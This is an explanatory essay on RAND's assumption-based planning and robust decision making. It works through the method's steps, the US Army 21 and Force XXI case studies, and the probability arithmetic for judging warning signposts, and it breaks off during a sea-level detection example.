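# Assumption-based planning and robust decision making: finding a plan's weak assumptions, watching them and hedging

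## Why plan around assumptions instead of a forecast?

Assumption-based planning is a method for testing a plan. Its users list the beliefs about the future on which the plan depends, pick out those that events could overturn, and decide in advance how they will notice if one fails and what they will do about it. Robust decision making is a newer, related method that relies on computers. Analysts run a proposed strategy through a model under thousands of different futures and look for the conditions in which the strategy fails. Researchers developed both methods largely at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces. Both methods address scenario mismatch, the gap between the future planners write for and the one in which they may have to act.

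### Planning for the most likely future

The usual way to plan for the distant future is to forecast it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, call this trend-based planning and break it into four steps. Planners gather and extrapolate data on trends, select the trends that matter, build a future world from them (typically a "most-likely" world with a few variations), and write a plan for that world. The result is easy to believe because a reader can follow the path from today's world to the projected one.

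This works in a stable world. For most of the forty years before 1993, American military planners could be reasonably certain that the Soviet Union was the main threat and would remain so for another 10 to 20 years, so they only had to work out how to meet it. Dewar and colleagues call this uncertainty about means, where the goal is settled but the best way to reach it is not. Uncertainty about ends, where planners cannot say what they should be preparing for, usually concerned only the period 25 or more years ahead. When the Soviet empire collapsed, planners faced it in the near and middle years too.

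Dewar and colleagues suggest, as a rough test, that a trend-based plan has a good foundation when the most likely world has about a 50 percent or better chance of coming about. Long-range projections rarely pass this test. Suppose a plan needs five independent trends to continue for twenty years, and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so. The chance that all five continue is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, and with ten such trends it falls to about 11 percent. Real trends are seldom independent, and if they tend to hold or break together, the chance that all continue is higher. The projected world may be more likely than any other single world one could describe, but the plan will probably meet a different one.

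A plan can also contain a forecast that nobody decided to make. James Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* describes a manufacturing company whose plans seemed to take for granted that the economic boom would continue. When Dewar and his colleagues pointed this out in late 2000, the head of planning was taken aback, then agreed that it would be prudent to think through a couple of downturns. The market turned before the company had properly done so. Dewar writes that the company was not entirely prepared for the downturn, though it did not come as a complete surprise.

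Cold War planners had ways of handling uncertainty. One was to plan for the worst case, a war in Central Europe that escalated to a nuclear exchange, and assume that forces able to handle that could handle anything smaller. Another was to fund every alternative at once, as the United States did in the Second World War with three separate routes to an atomic bomb. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, a 1997 test of the US Army's concept for its future operations, argue that neither approach suited the 1990s, because no remaining threat was large enough to include all the others and budgets had shrunk. The 1993 report points out that worst-case planning also combines every danger into one scenario, so when one danger recedes, planners can't tell which preparations to drop without starting the planning again.

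### Deep uncertainty

Forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, which RAND's Paul Davis distinguishes from normal uncertainty in *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012). Under normal uncertainty, people understand the phenomenon and know how to value the outcomes, so they can use standard tools such as calculating odds or changing one number in a model to see how far the answer moves. Uncertainty is deep when they do not know with confidence which model describes the phenomenon, what the relevant probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

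Davis's example of the normal kind is poker, where a player knows the deck, can work out the odds, and knows what a chip is worth. An army planner looking thirty years ahead may not know what will decide battles by then (the model), how likely a war with any given country is (the probabilities), or which results her government will count as success (the values). Disagreement has much the same effect as ignorance. The definition in the *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a series that includes a guide to robust decision making, covers cases where people do not agree on which model to use or how desirable the possible outcomes are.

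This distinction affects whether more forecasting will help. More data can sharpen an estimate of a known quantity in a model that people trust, but it helps much less when the model itself is in doubt. Davis lists shocks that planners have had to absorb, including the fall of the shah of Iran, the break-up of the Soviet Union, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the attacks of September 11, 2001. People typically judge any one such event unlikely, but Davis argues that at least one event on a long enough list is very likely to happen, and nobody knows which. In an invented example, twenty independent shocks with a 5 percent chance each give a 64 percent chance of at least one. A planner who ignores all twenty because each is unlikely will probably face a shock that the plan doesn't cover.

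Deep uncertainty is more common the further ahead a plan looks, and the Long Now Foundation (2004) reports a talk in which Dewar defined "long-term" as "characterized by deep uncertainty". But after 1989 the US Army faced it even in plans for the next few years.

### From Army 21 to a general method

Assumption-based planning began as a response to a forecast that seemed to extend too far into the future. In 1987 RAND started helping the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command with Army 21, an exercise to work out how the Army should operate up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had based it on extrapolated trends, which, Dewar and colleagues later wrote, "even at that time seemed of dubious merit" over such a long period.

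One proposed fix was to divide the work by date. Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988), in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, suggested that the Army use its existing doctrine as a baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and compare contrasting visions for the period 30 to 40 years out, since projections at that range are "necessarily highly speculative". Dewar's group instead started from what planners could know, the assumptions behind the present plan, and worked outwards. Dewar and Levin (1992), in *Assumption-Based Planning for Army 21*, described how the method was applied to the Army's exercise, and the 1993 report set out the general method.

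Another line of work at RAND produced a similar approach. In *National Security Planning in an Era of Uncertainty*, Davis (1989) proposed combining a core strategy with one for shaping the environment and one for hedging. In 2012, he described the Army work as independent and very similar. The fact that two groups reached the same answer at the same time suggests that the need was real, though they shared an employer and many clients.

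According to the 1993 report, every element of the method already existed somewhere in the planning literature, but no other method was identical to it. The report considered its use of assumptions and its strong aversion to risk to be what set it apart. It also conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works. It judged the method by whether planners found it useful, and on that basis declared it a success. This is a weak test, since planners can find a method useful and still be unprepared for what happens. By 2002, according to Dewar, people had applied the method to planning in the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, in at least two foreign militaries, and in organisations ranging from a small specialty shop to a large water district.

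Robust decision making came out of a different argument, about what computer models are for. In the early 1980s RAND was putting much effort into combat simulations. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982 and a British task force set out for the islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations gave insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered how useful that insight was. One answer, developed over the next decade or so, was to run an imperfect model many times under different assumptions and learn from all the results where a strategy does well and where it does badly. Davis traces an important step to work on climate change in 1996, in which RAND researchers built later adjustments into the strategies they compared, reasoning that governments usually revisit such decisions.

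Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists four components of the method: decision analysis (formal methods for structuring a choice), assumption-based planning, scenarios, and exploratory modelling (running a model many times). He writes that the computing is meant to improve decisions, not predictions. Analysts look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

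### The five steps on a dinner plan

Dewar explains assumption-based planning with a simple example in which someone wants to take a special guest to dinner on Friday, on the patio of a nice restaurant.

1. List the assumptions. Both people are free on Friday, the restaurant has a table on the patio, the evening is warm, the traffic is tolerable and the host can afford the bill.

2. Find the weak points. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. The guest's availability is load-bearing whoever the guest is. On a first date it may be very vulnerable, while for a spouse's birthday it is probably solid.

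3. Choose signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming weaker or failing. A forecast on Friday morning of rain that evening is one. So is the guest answering "no".

4. Take shaping actions, which are meant to keep an assumption true. The host can reserve the table, check that there is petrol in the car, and have a mechanic look at the car if it has been acting up.

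5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption failing anyway. The host can ask a neighbour today about borrowing a car on Friday, or join a motoring club that rescues stranded drivers.

Repairing the car is a shaping action because it makes a breakdown less likely, while joining the motoring club is a hedge because it only makes the consequences milder. The host can't shape the weather, so can only watch it and hedge. Sometimes an organisation would be better off if an assumption failed, in which case a shaping action may hasten the failure.

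The assumption most likely to ruin the evening may be one that the host never wrote down. Dewar's example is that the guest will love a seafood menu. Once the host notices this assumption, they can check it by asking the guest when they invite them. Dewar considers catching such oversights the main value of the method, because good planners confront uncertainty anyway and the five steps give them a second check for what they have missed.

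### What the method leaves to others

The dinner had to be planned before anyone could test the plan. Dewar calls assumption-based planning a "post-planning" tool. It is mainly for testing existing plans, though his last chapter explores other uses. The five steps leave out what to do if every assumption holds, so they do not produce a plan. According to the 1993 report, this omission is deliberate, because a detailed schedule for the expected future discourages planners from considering that the goal itself may change.

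They also learned that the method needs a plan in which somebody has made hard choices. They tried it on an early draft of the Army Modernization Memorandum, a ranked list of every equipment improvement the Army should consider if money were no object. They found only very general assumptions, because the list covered almost anything that could happen. Once the Army applied a budget, its choices about what to give up revealed a much narrower view of what would matter in the future, and the list was ready for testing.

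Assumption-based planning looks for the futures that would break a particular plan, whereas forecasting looks for the most likely future. Planners may still use forecasts, but the plan does not depend on any of them being right. Ordinary scenario planning also considers several futures, but its practitioners often begin with the outside world. Dewar complains that organisations commission well-researched scenarios from consultants and then struggle to connect them with their own planning problems. In assumption-based planning, the scenario starts from a broken assumption. For example, a dinner host imagines that the car has died on the way to the restaurant on Friday evening, then asks what they should have done on Wednesday. Scenarios built this way are bound to be relevant to the plan, though Dewar does not claim that they form a complete set. He also accepts that the method will reveal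 few surprises in a fairly stable world, and the 1993 report recommends simpler tools such as trend extrapolation for many short-range plans.

In 1998 the Project on Defense Alternatives criticized the whole turn away from forecasts. It described a new type of Pentagon partisan, the "uncertainty hawk", who thinks any danger that seems remotely possible deserves attention and puts less weight on concrete assessment of interests, adversaries and trends. The criticism covers a family of methods that the group traces to RAND in the late 1980s, and it is partly fair to assumption-based planning. An event has only to be plausible to count, nobody has to give it a probability, and the 1993 report describes the method as averse to risk by design. Starting from the plan does limit the search, since an event matters only if it would break something the plan heavily depends on. Dewar grants that a meteorite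 could hit the restaurant but does not suggest preparing for it. The method still has no formula for separating the plausible from the fanciful, so planners have to judge.

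## How do planners find the assumptions a plan depends on?

Plans rarely list their assumptions. Planners write down what they expect the world to look like and what they will do, but they leave out much of the reasoning that connects the two. The first two steps of assumption-based planning recover that reasoning by listing the assumptions and finding the weak ones. The later steps depend on this list because planners can't set a signpost for an assumption they haven't noticed.

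### What counts as an assumption

The 1993 RAND report defined an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left the assertion's truth out of the definition. One of their examples is the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which counts as an assumption because somebody worked out the number from indirect evidence, even though it sounds like a fact. Another is the statement that the Russian army will be the most significant military threat to the United States, which some people would insist is a fact.

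American joint military doctrine defines assumptions more narrowly than RAND does. Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes a definition in which a fact is information that planners know to be true, such as the verified position of enemy forces, while an assumption is a supposition. A planner using that definition could treat the tank count as a fact and never test it. RAND's definition counts such beliefs as assumptions. Dewar and colleagues thought that the judgments most likely to cause serious disruption were those an organisation had come to treat as "facts".

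In *A taxonomy of assumptions*, a chapter of his book on the method, Dewar (2002) changed "assertion" to "a judgment or evaluation" and dropped the reference to current operations. In the 1993 report, plans were already the preferred starting point. Current operations often mix old plans with improvised adjustments, so the reasons behind them are hard to recover. Events may also have already overturned some of their assumptions, and people find it hard to think seriously about beliefs they know are out of date.

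Explicit assumptions appear in the plan. Some are directed, meaning a higher authority tells the planners to make them, for example that NATO will still exist in 15 years. Others are elected, meaning the planners choose them, for example that no major nuclear exchange will occur.

Implicit assumptions do not appear in the plan, either because planners have not recognised them or because they have suppressed them. The Army concept that RAND tested for Army 21 rested on an unrecognised assumption that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons. It also rested on a suppressed assumption that the country would still have a separate Army in 15 years, which Army officers may not want to discuss in an Army document. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether a suppressed assumption should stay suppressed, but they want planners to review it occasionally, in private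 if necessary.

The method mainly covers assumptions about the outside world. In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, a 2015 paper on long-lived engineering systems, Iley and Bil point out that it deals with what the future may hold, but not with how planners hope the plan will perform. This shortens the list of assumptions, but a bad plan can still pass the test, since the Army could be right about the wars it will face and still be wrong about how to fight them.

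### The negation test

Many assumptions on a full list matter little to the plan. To find the load-bearing ones, planners ask of each assumption whether the plan would have to change significantly if that assumption were false.

The Army's concept assumed that the Army would fight combined, meaning alongside the forces of other nations, and the Army had spent a great deal of energy and money preparing for this. But it would operate in the same way if it had to fight a war alone, so the assumption fails the test. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. If they were not, the concept would be in serious trouble, so this assumption passes. At the time, RAND called assumptions that pass "important", though Dewar and colleagues conceded that this was not the usual meaning of the word. The term in the 2002 book, "load-bearing", makes it clearer that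 the test is about how much the plan depends on an assumption, not how much people care about it.

Whether negating an assumption would change the plan depends on how planners word the negation. Fighting one war without allies may change little, but an army that could never count on another country's ports, airfields or supplies would need a different plan. When RAND later tested the Army's Force XXI concept, one of the implicit assumptions it found was that "host nation support will be forthcoming". Planners who consider only the mildest negation of an assumption about allies may dismiss a load-bearing assumption, so they would do better to consider the strongest plausible negation as well.

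An assumption's importance also depends on what the plan does about it. The main Force XXI document stated that operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, would need a lot of soldiers. Dewar and colleagues argue that if the Army makes no provision for this, it is assuming that it already has enough soldiers, and the plan depends on this. If the Army redesigns its forces to handle both conventional war and these other operations, the plan depends much less on the original statement. Revising a plan can therefore make an assumption more or less important even when nothing in the world has changed, so planners need to repeat the test after each major revision.

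### What could break an assumption?

A load-bearing assumption needs further attention only if it is also vulnerable. Every assumption is vulnerable given unlimited time, so planners judge vulnerability within the planning horizon. They look for what the 1993 report calls elements of change, which are events or conditions that differ from today's world, could plausibly occur before the horizon, and are relevant to the organisation and its plans.

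People can misjudge the last two conditions. Technical experts tend to underestimate how quickly change can happen. Others see a change coming but decide it won't affect them. In the report's example, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch, treated it as a curiosity, and lost their dominance of the market to Japan.

An assumption can usually fail in several ways, and planners should record all the plausible ones. For decades the U.S. Army assumed that it would have large forces stationed in Europe. An enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Army to leave, American voters could have forced a withdrawal, the United States could have disbanded its army, or the threat could have disappeared. The last of these happened, and Dewar and colleagues admit that planners would not have picked it as the most plausible. Their rule of thumb is therefore to count an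 assumption as vulnerable if any plausible event would break it, even if other events seem more plausible.

The rule is hard to follow when the list gets long. If planners have to shorten the list, the report recommends dropping the pairs of assumption and event with the lowest risk, defined roughly as importance multiplied by probability. This brings probability back into a method that was meant to avoid it. The report gives the end of the Soviet threat as an example of what planners might have cut on these grounds. It advises planners to avoid cutting where possible, which helps only if the organisation has enough people to work through a long list.

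Steps 1 and 2 also call for different people. Finding a plan's assumptions requires someone who knows the organisation well. Outsiders may be better at thinking of events that could break those assumptions, because they are less attached to the organisation's view of the future.

### Army 21, step by step

For Army 21, RAND's team chose to test the AirLand Battle-Future Umbrella Concept, a draft of how the Army would fight up to 15 years ahead. The Army was still revising it, so the team used only documents published by September 1990. They extracted about two dozen assumptions and discussed them with the concept's developers. The two groups agreed on 23 assumptions, of which 15 were explicit and 8 implicit.

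The 1993 report lists nine of these as a sample. They include assumptions that the Army would conduct joint operations with the other services, that opposing forces would be mixed together on the battlefield, and that the enemy could come from anywhere but would more likely come from a less developed country. Looking back, the team judged that only the implicit assumptions in the sample, the ones not written down in the plan, were arguably load-bearing.

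Next, the team looked for events that could break the assumptions over the following 25 to 30 years. They used a Delphi exercise, a technique developed at RAND for collecting expert opinion without letting a dominant person sway the group. They asked each expert to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. The expert had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of operating, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. No question could depend on the answer to another.

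The exercise had three rounds:

1. Each expert wrote ten questions alone.
2. Everyone saw all the questions and wrote a new list of ten.
3. Each expert ranked the questions on their second list and explained how each was connected to changes in the Army's way of operating.

The sleeping story was meant to stop people from extrapolating from the news, and the yes-or-no rule kept their questions concrete. The questions also showed what each expert thought might change, because nobody used one on something they were sure would stay the same.

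Sixteen people began the exercise and 14 finished it. They had experience in the State Department, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Congressional Budget Office and the armed services. All of them worked at RAND, and nearly half were serving officers on assignment there. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that the group was small and came from one institution, but they were confident that it covered much of the expertise they wanted. Dewar's team considered an event plausible because these experts were concerned about it, so an event that none of the 16 thought of had little chance of entering the analysis.

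The team then matched the questions with the assumptions in group discussions, without a systematic procedure. The 14 people who finished had up to 140 questions between them, and the process produced four pairs of assumption and event. The team added a second question to each pair to make the imagined future more specific.

| Assumption | Question about a change that could break it | Second question |
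|---|---|---|
| The Army will continue to play a primary role in maintaining global stability. | Is the United States still the world's policeman? | Has the United Nations become a cohesive body able to enforce sanctions by military means? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility. | Does any nation have a military force that could threaten the United States or its national policy? | Is there a rival superpower that could destroy the United States? |
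| The new concept will cover most of the Army's operations. | Did the Army take on more domestic missions? | Are there severe environmental threats that could lead the United States to intervene? |
| American long-range systems will be militarily effective. | Have there been major breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion and transport? | Do projectile weapons still dominate the battlefield? |

Some of the questions challenge their paired assumptions more directly than others. A strong United Nations with its own capable forces would directly undermine the Army's role as a world policeman. But a nation could threaten the United States without matching its surveillance or long-range weapons, so the question in the second row doesn't fully challenge the assumption it is paired with. The team had to supply the missing steps when it turned each pair into a detailed future world.

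### When several assumptions fail together

RAND's team imagined four worlds, each with one broken assumption, but two or more assumptions could fail in the same world. Suppose there are M pairs, each made up of an assumption and an event that could break it. Each pair either occurs or doesn't, so there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations of failures, excluding the case where nothing fails. Four pairs give 15 combinations and ten give 1,023. If each of the 23 assumptions on the Army 21 list had one event that could break it, there would be more than 8 million combinations.

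No staff could write a response to each of the 2^M − 1 combinations, so the method treats each pair on its own, which leaves M cases. Dewar and colleagues accept that some combinations may have effects that the single failures do not. They allow planners to examine a combination if someone can clearly show that it needs special attention, but they want this to be the exception.

This shortcut is most reasonable when the failures are unrelated. If four independent assumptions each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.1 to the fourth power, or 0.01 percent, which planners can reasonably ignore. But if one event with a 10 percent chance would break all four, the chance that all four fail is 10 percent, a thousand times higher, even though each assumption's own chance of failing is still 10 percent.

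In the 1993 report's chapter on signposts, for example, Dewar and colleagues write that signs of a Soviet break-up in 1985 would have weakened assumptions about nuclear deterrence, where to base forces, containment and the future of NATO. They saw that a single signpost could be used to monitor several assumptions, but they did not apply this idea to the responses, which planners still design for one failure at a time.

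This can produce hedges that depend on each other's assumptions. For example, an army might hedge against its long-range weapons failing by arranging to rely more on allies, and hedge against losing its allies by buying more long-range weapons. Each hedge makes sense on its own, but both fail if an enemy finds a way to defeat the weapons and the allies then decide that the alliance can no longer protect them.

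Planners can catch much of this without examining every combination. They can sort the pairs by event instead of by assumption and look for events that appear more than once. The work then grows with the number of events, which is manageable. They could then imagine one world for each shared cause and check whether the hedges still work in it. This would fit within the exception that RAND allows and require only the list from step 2.

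Iley and Bil make a related criticism. They compared assumption-based planning with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a system could fail, why, and what would follow. They found no explicit step for causes in assumption-based planning, and argued that planners can hardly choose a remedy without knowing the cause. The criticism is partly unfair, since planners ask in step 2 how each assumption could break. But they can answer that question separately for every assumption without noticing that several answers give the same cause.

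### Finding what the authors left out

The Army 21 team found implicit assumptions by reading closely and building up evidence. To argue that the concept depended on long-range weapons, they had to show where it used them, how their absence would weaken it, and that it included no guidance on what to do if they failed. Statements that reflect a choice are the best place to start. For example, "We will stress offensive operations" suggests that the planners believe something about the world that makes attack better than defence. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" suggests very little, because no army sets out to produce the worst. It is informative only if the planners are choosing between a few excellent soldiers and many mediocre ones.

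For Force XXI, RAND used a more mechanical technique, which Dewar's 2002 book also illustrates. A typical military plan describes the future world in one part and the organisation's actions in another. This makes it easy to check whether each part is consistent, but hard to see which action responds to which belief. Dewar and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences in the main document that contained the word "will" into statements about the world and statements about what the Army would do, since Army writers tended to use the word for both. They found the remaining statements in a few sentences with words such as "can", "may", "must" and "therefore".

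The RAND team then tried to link each statement about the world to an action with a "therefore", a stage they called "rationalizing" the plan. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) explain that RAND added this stage because Force XXI was incomplete. Some statements had a clear response and others only a weak one, but the items the team could not link were more revealing.

When the plan made a statement about the world but included no action in response, the Army usually had not yet decided what to do. One example was the need for many soldiers in operations other than war. Occasionally, the statement did not belong in the plan. For example, the plan stated that Asia would require more attention than any other region, but a single person had suggested that sentence in a comment on the draft, and Army planners widely rejected it.

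An action with no stated reason pointed to an implicit assumption. For example, the document required all acquisition systems, which find targets, to have links to the weapons that attack them, but it did not explain why. The team wrote down the missing assumption that a shorter time between sensing and shooting is always better. They could then see that if the time became short enough, soldiers might fire before establishing whether the target was friend or foe.

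Dewar suggests several ways to find more assumptions in *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, the first chapter of the 2002 book. One is to show the list to people who did not work on the plan and tell them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. These readers often want to add something obvious that is missing, and Dewar writes that some of the most critical assumptions are found this way.

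Planners can also look for assumptions that the plan itself creates. In Dewar's example, a company responds to a cheaper competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way. The investment stretches its finances, so the company now depends on interest rates staying stable for three years. Planners who analyzed the outside world before the company chose its strategy would have missed this dependence.

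Successful plans need checking too. When a plan works, people forget the assumptions that made it work, but those assumptions survive in standard procedures and habits. Because everyone accepts them, there may be nobody who can challenge them.

### Does the search find what matters?

The Force XXI work gives a rough idea of how complete one team's list is. RAND identified 51 explicit and 21 implicit assumptions, and the concept's developers acknowledged that it rested on the implicit ones. The Army then sent the list to planners on its staff and in its major commands. More than 80 percent replied, and they proposed about three dozen more implicit assumptions.

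Nobody had yet checked these additions with the concept's developers, and some may not have been real assumptions. But if only 12 were, RAND's team had missed 12 of 33 implicit assumptions after analysing the document sentence by sentence. The additions included two very basic assumptions, that the Army could successfully replace labour with technology and that it could afford Force XXI. Both are partly about whether the plan would work, which the method covers least.

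This supports Dewar's advice to show the list to other people and counts against relying on one team's list. The 1993 report does not claim that planners can find every assumption. It says the list should become more complete as they repeat the process in each planning cycle, and that missing an assumption is less serious than failing to work on those already found. This is reasonable if planners have time for enough cycles. The manufacturer whose plans relied on a continuing boom had identified that assumption but still ran out of time to deal with it.

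Other evidence comes mostly from the people who developed the method. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, which often amazes the planners. He also writes that the Army changed its doctrine after RAND pointed out that the doctrine depended on a lead in long-range weapons, although that assumption later became more secure. These accounts suggest that the search finds assumptions planners had missed, but we can't tell from them how many an ordinary careful review would have found.

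A better test would give two groups the same plan, teach only one of them the techniques, and compare the load-bearing assumptions each group finds. Neither the Army 21 project nor the Force XXI project had such a comparison group. The techniques may also be hard for beginners. BetterEvaluation's *Assumption based planning tool*, a page for people who evaluate programmes, presents a version by the evaluator Bob Williams. He combined assumption-based planning with another method because of "most people's inability to work with assumptions". This is a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement, but experienced analysts ran RAND's own applications, so those applications don't test whether beginners can use the techniques.

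Even a good search fails if the organisation ignores what it finds. Dewar opens his book with a scene from 1940 in which American officers meet to identify events that could lead to conflict. One suggests the attack that later happened, a Japanese air attack on a US Navy base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea without considering it.

To guard against this, the 1993 report tells planners to include an assumption when in doubt, and to remove one only with the agreement or authority of the organisation's leaders. This stops a planning staff from quietly dropping an awkward assumption, but it gives the final decision to people who may have the most invested in the current plan. The report describes an example of this danger from the 1920s, when the Army bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare. The work survived only because some officers had the political skill to protect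 it.

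## What makes a good warning sign, and how early can it warn?

Once planners know which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, they need signposts to show when one starts to fail. Dewar and colleagues want planners to set signposts even if the plan needs no other changes today.

The difficult part of their definition is that a signpost must "clearly" indicate a change in an assumption's vulnerability. It has to be unambiguous, so that people who see it can agree on what it means, and genuine, not staged to mislead them. RAND's team expected ambiguity to be the harder problem.

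### Clear signs and genuine signs

The Army 21 workshop encountered both problems. In one of its imagined worlds, other countries had acquired weapons that made American long-range systems ineffective. Participants found usable signposts for this world, including demonstrations of technology that could defeat stealth or precision guidance, and the delivery of such technology to troops. Specialists knew roughly how long it takes to get from a demonstration to delivery, so they could also use a demonstration to estimate when the assumption that the American systems work would fail. A war in which those systems plainly failed would be an even clearer sign, but it would come too late, as it did for those surprised by anti-tank weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War.

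In another imagined world, the United Nations had replaced the United States as the main global peacekeeper. An obvious signpost is the UN stepping in to settle a conflict, but Dewar and colleagues thought that one intervention would not be enough, and that even seven in the next seven conflicts, or three in the next four, would leave room for doubt. The workshop also considered signs, such as violent unrest or a seriously worsening economy, that the Army was turning towards domestic work. Participants tried hard but found no single incident that would clearly show this world was emerging. Clear signs can be found for some political changes, since planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell had some success in spotting Soviet reform.

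The two tests can give opposite results. A weapons demonstration has a fairly clear meaning, but a government can rig one or hide a real programme. A UN deployment is hard to fake, but its meaning is open to argument. Where deception is likely, planners should prefer signs that are expensive to fake. Announcing a new missile costs an enemy almost nothing, but equipping several brigades with it costs nearly as much as having the real capability.

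For ambiguous signs, RAND advises collecting instances. A conflict in which the UN steps in instead of the United States is a corroborating instance, which suggests that the assumption is weakening, while one in which the United States leads as before is countervailing. Planners then judge what collection of instances would be clear enough. The 1993 method gives no rule for this judgment, but probability theory does.

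### How much should one warning count?

Suppose planners think an assumption has a 10 percent chance of failing. Suppose also that their signpost fires (the event occurs, or the measurement passes the threshold) in 80 percent of the cases where the assumption fails and in 15 percent of those where it holds.

In 1,000 such cases, the assumption fails in 100 and holds in 900. The signpost fires in 80 of the failures and misses the other 20. It also gives a false alarm in 135 of the 900 cases where nothing is wrong. It therefore fires 215 times in total, and 80 of those warnings are real, or about 37 percent:

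0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9) ≈ 0.37

If the signpost fires, failure is nearly four times as likely as before, but the assumption will still probably hold. If it doesn't fire, the chance of failure falls to about 2.5 percent.

Because most assumptions on a list will hold, the chance of failure after a signpost fires depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the signpost caught every failure instead of 80 percent of them, one firing would raise the chance of failure only to 43 percent. If it still caught 80 percent but gave false alarms in 5 percent of cases instead of 15, one firing would raise the chance to 64 percent. Planners tend to ask whether they would see a sign if the assumption were failing, but they also need to ask how often they would see it if nothing were wrong.

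The same calculation applies to the UN's interventions. Suppose the UN would lead in 80 percent of new conflicts if it had taken over as peacekeeper, and in 40 percent if it had not. If the initial chance of a takeover is 10 percent, seven interventions in seven conflicts would raise it to about 93 percent. Three in four would raise it only to about 23 percent, because the one conflict without an intervention cancels much of the evidence from the others. Some conflicts are also more informative than others. Dewar and colleagues considered the UN deployment in Croatia an ambiguous sign because the struggle there was within a country, not between countries.

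All these percentages are invented, and for most strategic assumptions nobody has a thousand past cases to estimate real ones from. But rough guesses are enough to reject a bad signpost. If planners believe a sign would appear about as often whether or not the assumption was failing, they learn little by watching for it.

### Two warnings from one cause

A second signpost can help a great deal. If two signposts have the rates above and both fire, the chance of failure rises to about 76 percent. In 1,000 cases, both fire in 64 of the 100 failures but in only about 20 of the 900 cases where the assumption holds. If only one fires, the chance is about 12 percent, close to the original 10 percent.

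This calculation requires the signposts to be independent. Among the cases where the assumption holds, a false alarm from one must not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Among the cases where it fails, the same must be true of correct warnings. Real signposts often aren't independent. Suppose two intelligence agencies report that an enemy has fielded a new radar, but rely on the same informant. Whenever one is wrong, so is the other. Both reports then appear in 80 of the 100 failures and 135 of the 900 other cases, and the chance of failure stays at 37 percent. A planner who treated the reports as independent would think it was twice as high.

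Partial dependence causes much of the same problem. If the second agency relies on the shared informant in half of all cases and works independently in the rest, two reports raise the estimated chance of failure to about 48 percent. Planners should trace each signpost back to its source and check whether one mistake, rumour or unusual year could set off several of them at once.

Planners also have to decide how many signposts must fire before they act. Suppose two independent signposts each catch 80 percent of failures and have a 15 percent false alarm rate. Acting when either fires catches 96 percent of failures but gives a false alarm in 28 percent of the cases where the assumption holds. Acting only when both fire cuts false alarms to about 2 percent but misses 36 percent of failures. False alarms also become more likely as the list of signposts grows. If planners watch 20 independent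 signposts for 20 sound assumptions, each with a 15 percent false alarm rate, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will fire, and they can expect about three to. An organisation that treats every false alarm as an emergency will soon stop paying attention to the signposts.

One solution is to chain signposts, so that people start watching for one only after they have seen another. Dewar and colleagues allow for this but don't develop it. For example, a weapons demonstration could prompt an expensive search for production lines. At the rates above, the army would need that search in only 215 of 1,000 cases. But chaining misses as many failures as any rule that requires both signs, and the army has to wait for the signs one after the other.

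### Warning in time

Even a clear and genuine signpost helps only if the warning time exceeds the lead time of the action planners have prepared. Warning time starts only when somebody notices the signpost, so slow detection shortens it, and slow decisions use up part of what remains.

Whether a signpost gives enough warning depends on the action it is meant to prompt. Suppose an enemy needs ten years to get from demonstrating a weapon to fielding it, and analysts need two years to be sure that the demonstration was real. That leaves eight years of warning. If leaders take a year to agree on a response and a countermeasure takes eight years to build, the countermeasure arrives a year after the weapon. But eight years is plenty of time to change how soldiers train, if that takes two years. Where the warning would be too short, planners have to consider acting without it.

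Earlier signs are often weaker, because more can happen between the sign and the failure. Dewar and colleagues take an example from Peter Schwartz, a writer on strategic planning. A publisher who wants to know whether people will read more books might watch childhood literacy rates, or count the new bookshops that survive for three years. Literacy rates could change many years before the children become customers, but the children may grow up to prefer television. A surviving bookshop is better evidence that people are buying books, but the publisher has to wait three years for it.

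### How long does the sea take to show an acceleration?

A coastal plan that assumes a steady rise in sea level will be in trouble if the rise speeds up, so planners want to detect an acceleration early. Sea level has advantages as a signpost because nobody can fake a rise, and records from some harbours go back to the nineteenth century. But it also varies from year to year and decade to decade with winds, air pressure and ocean conditions, and these swings can hide a change in the long-term rate.

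Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, asked when an acceleration would become detectable if the sea followed a particular path. They took records from ten tide gauges, the average of those gauges and a reconstruction of global sea level, and extended each of these 12 records to 2100 along four paths, with rises of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. To imitate natural variation, they added random noise with the same statistical properties as each record, repeating this 10,000 times for every combination of record and path.

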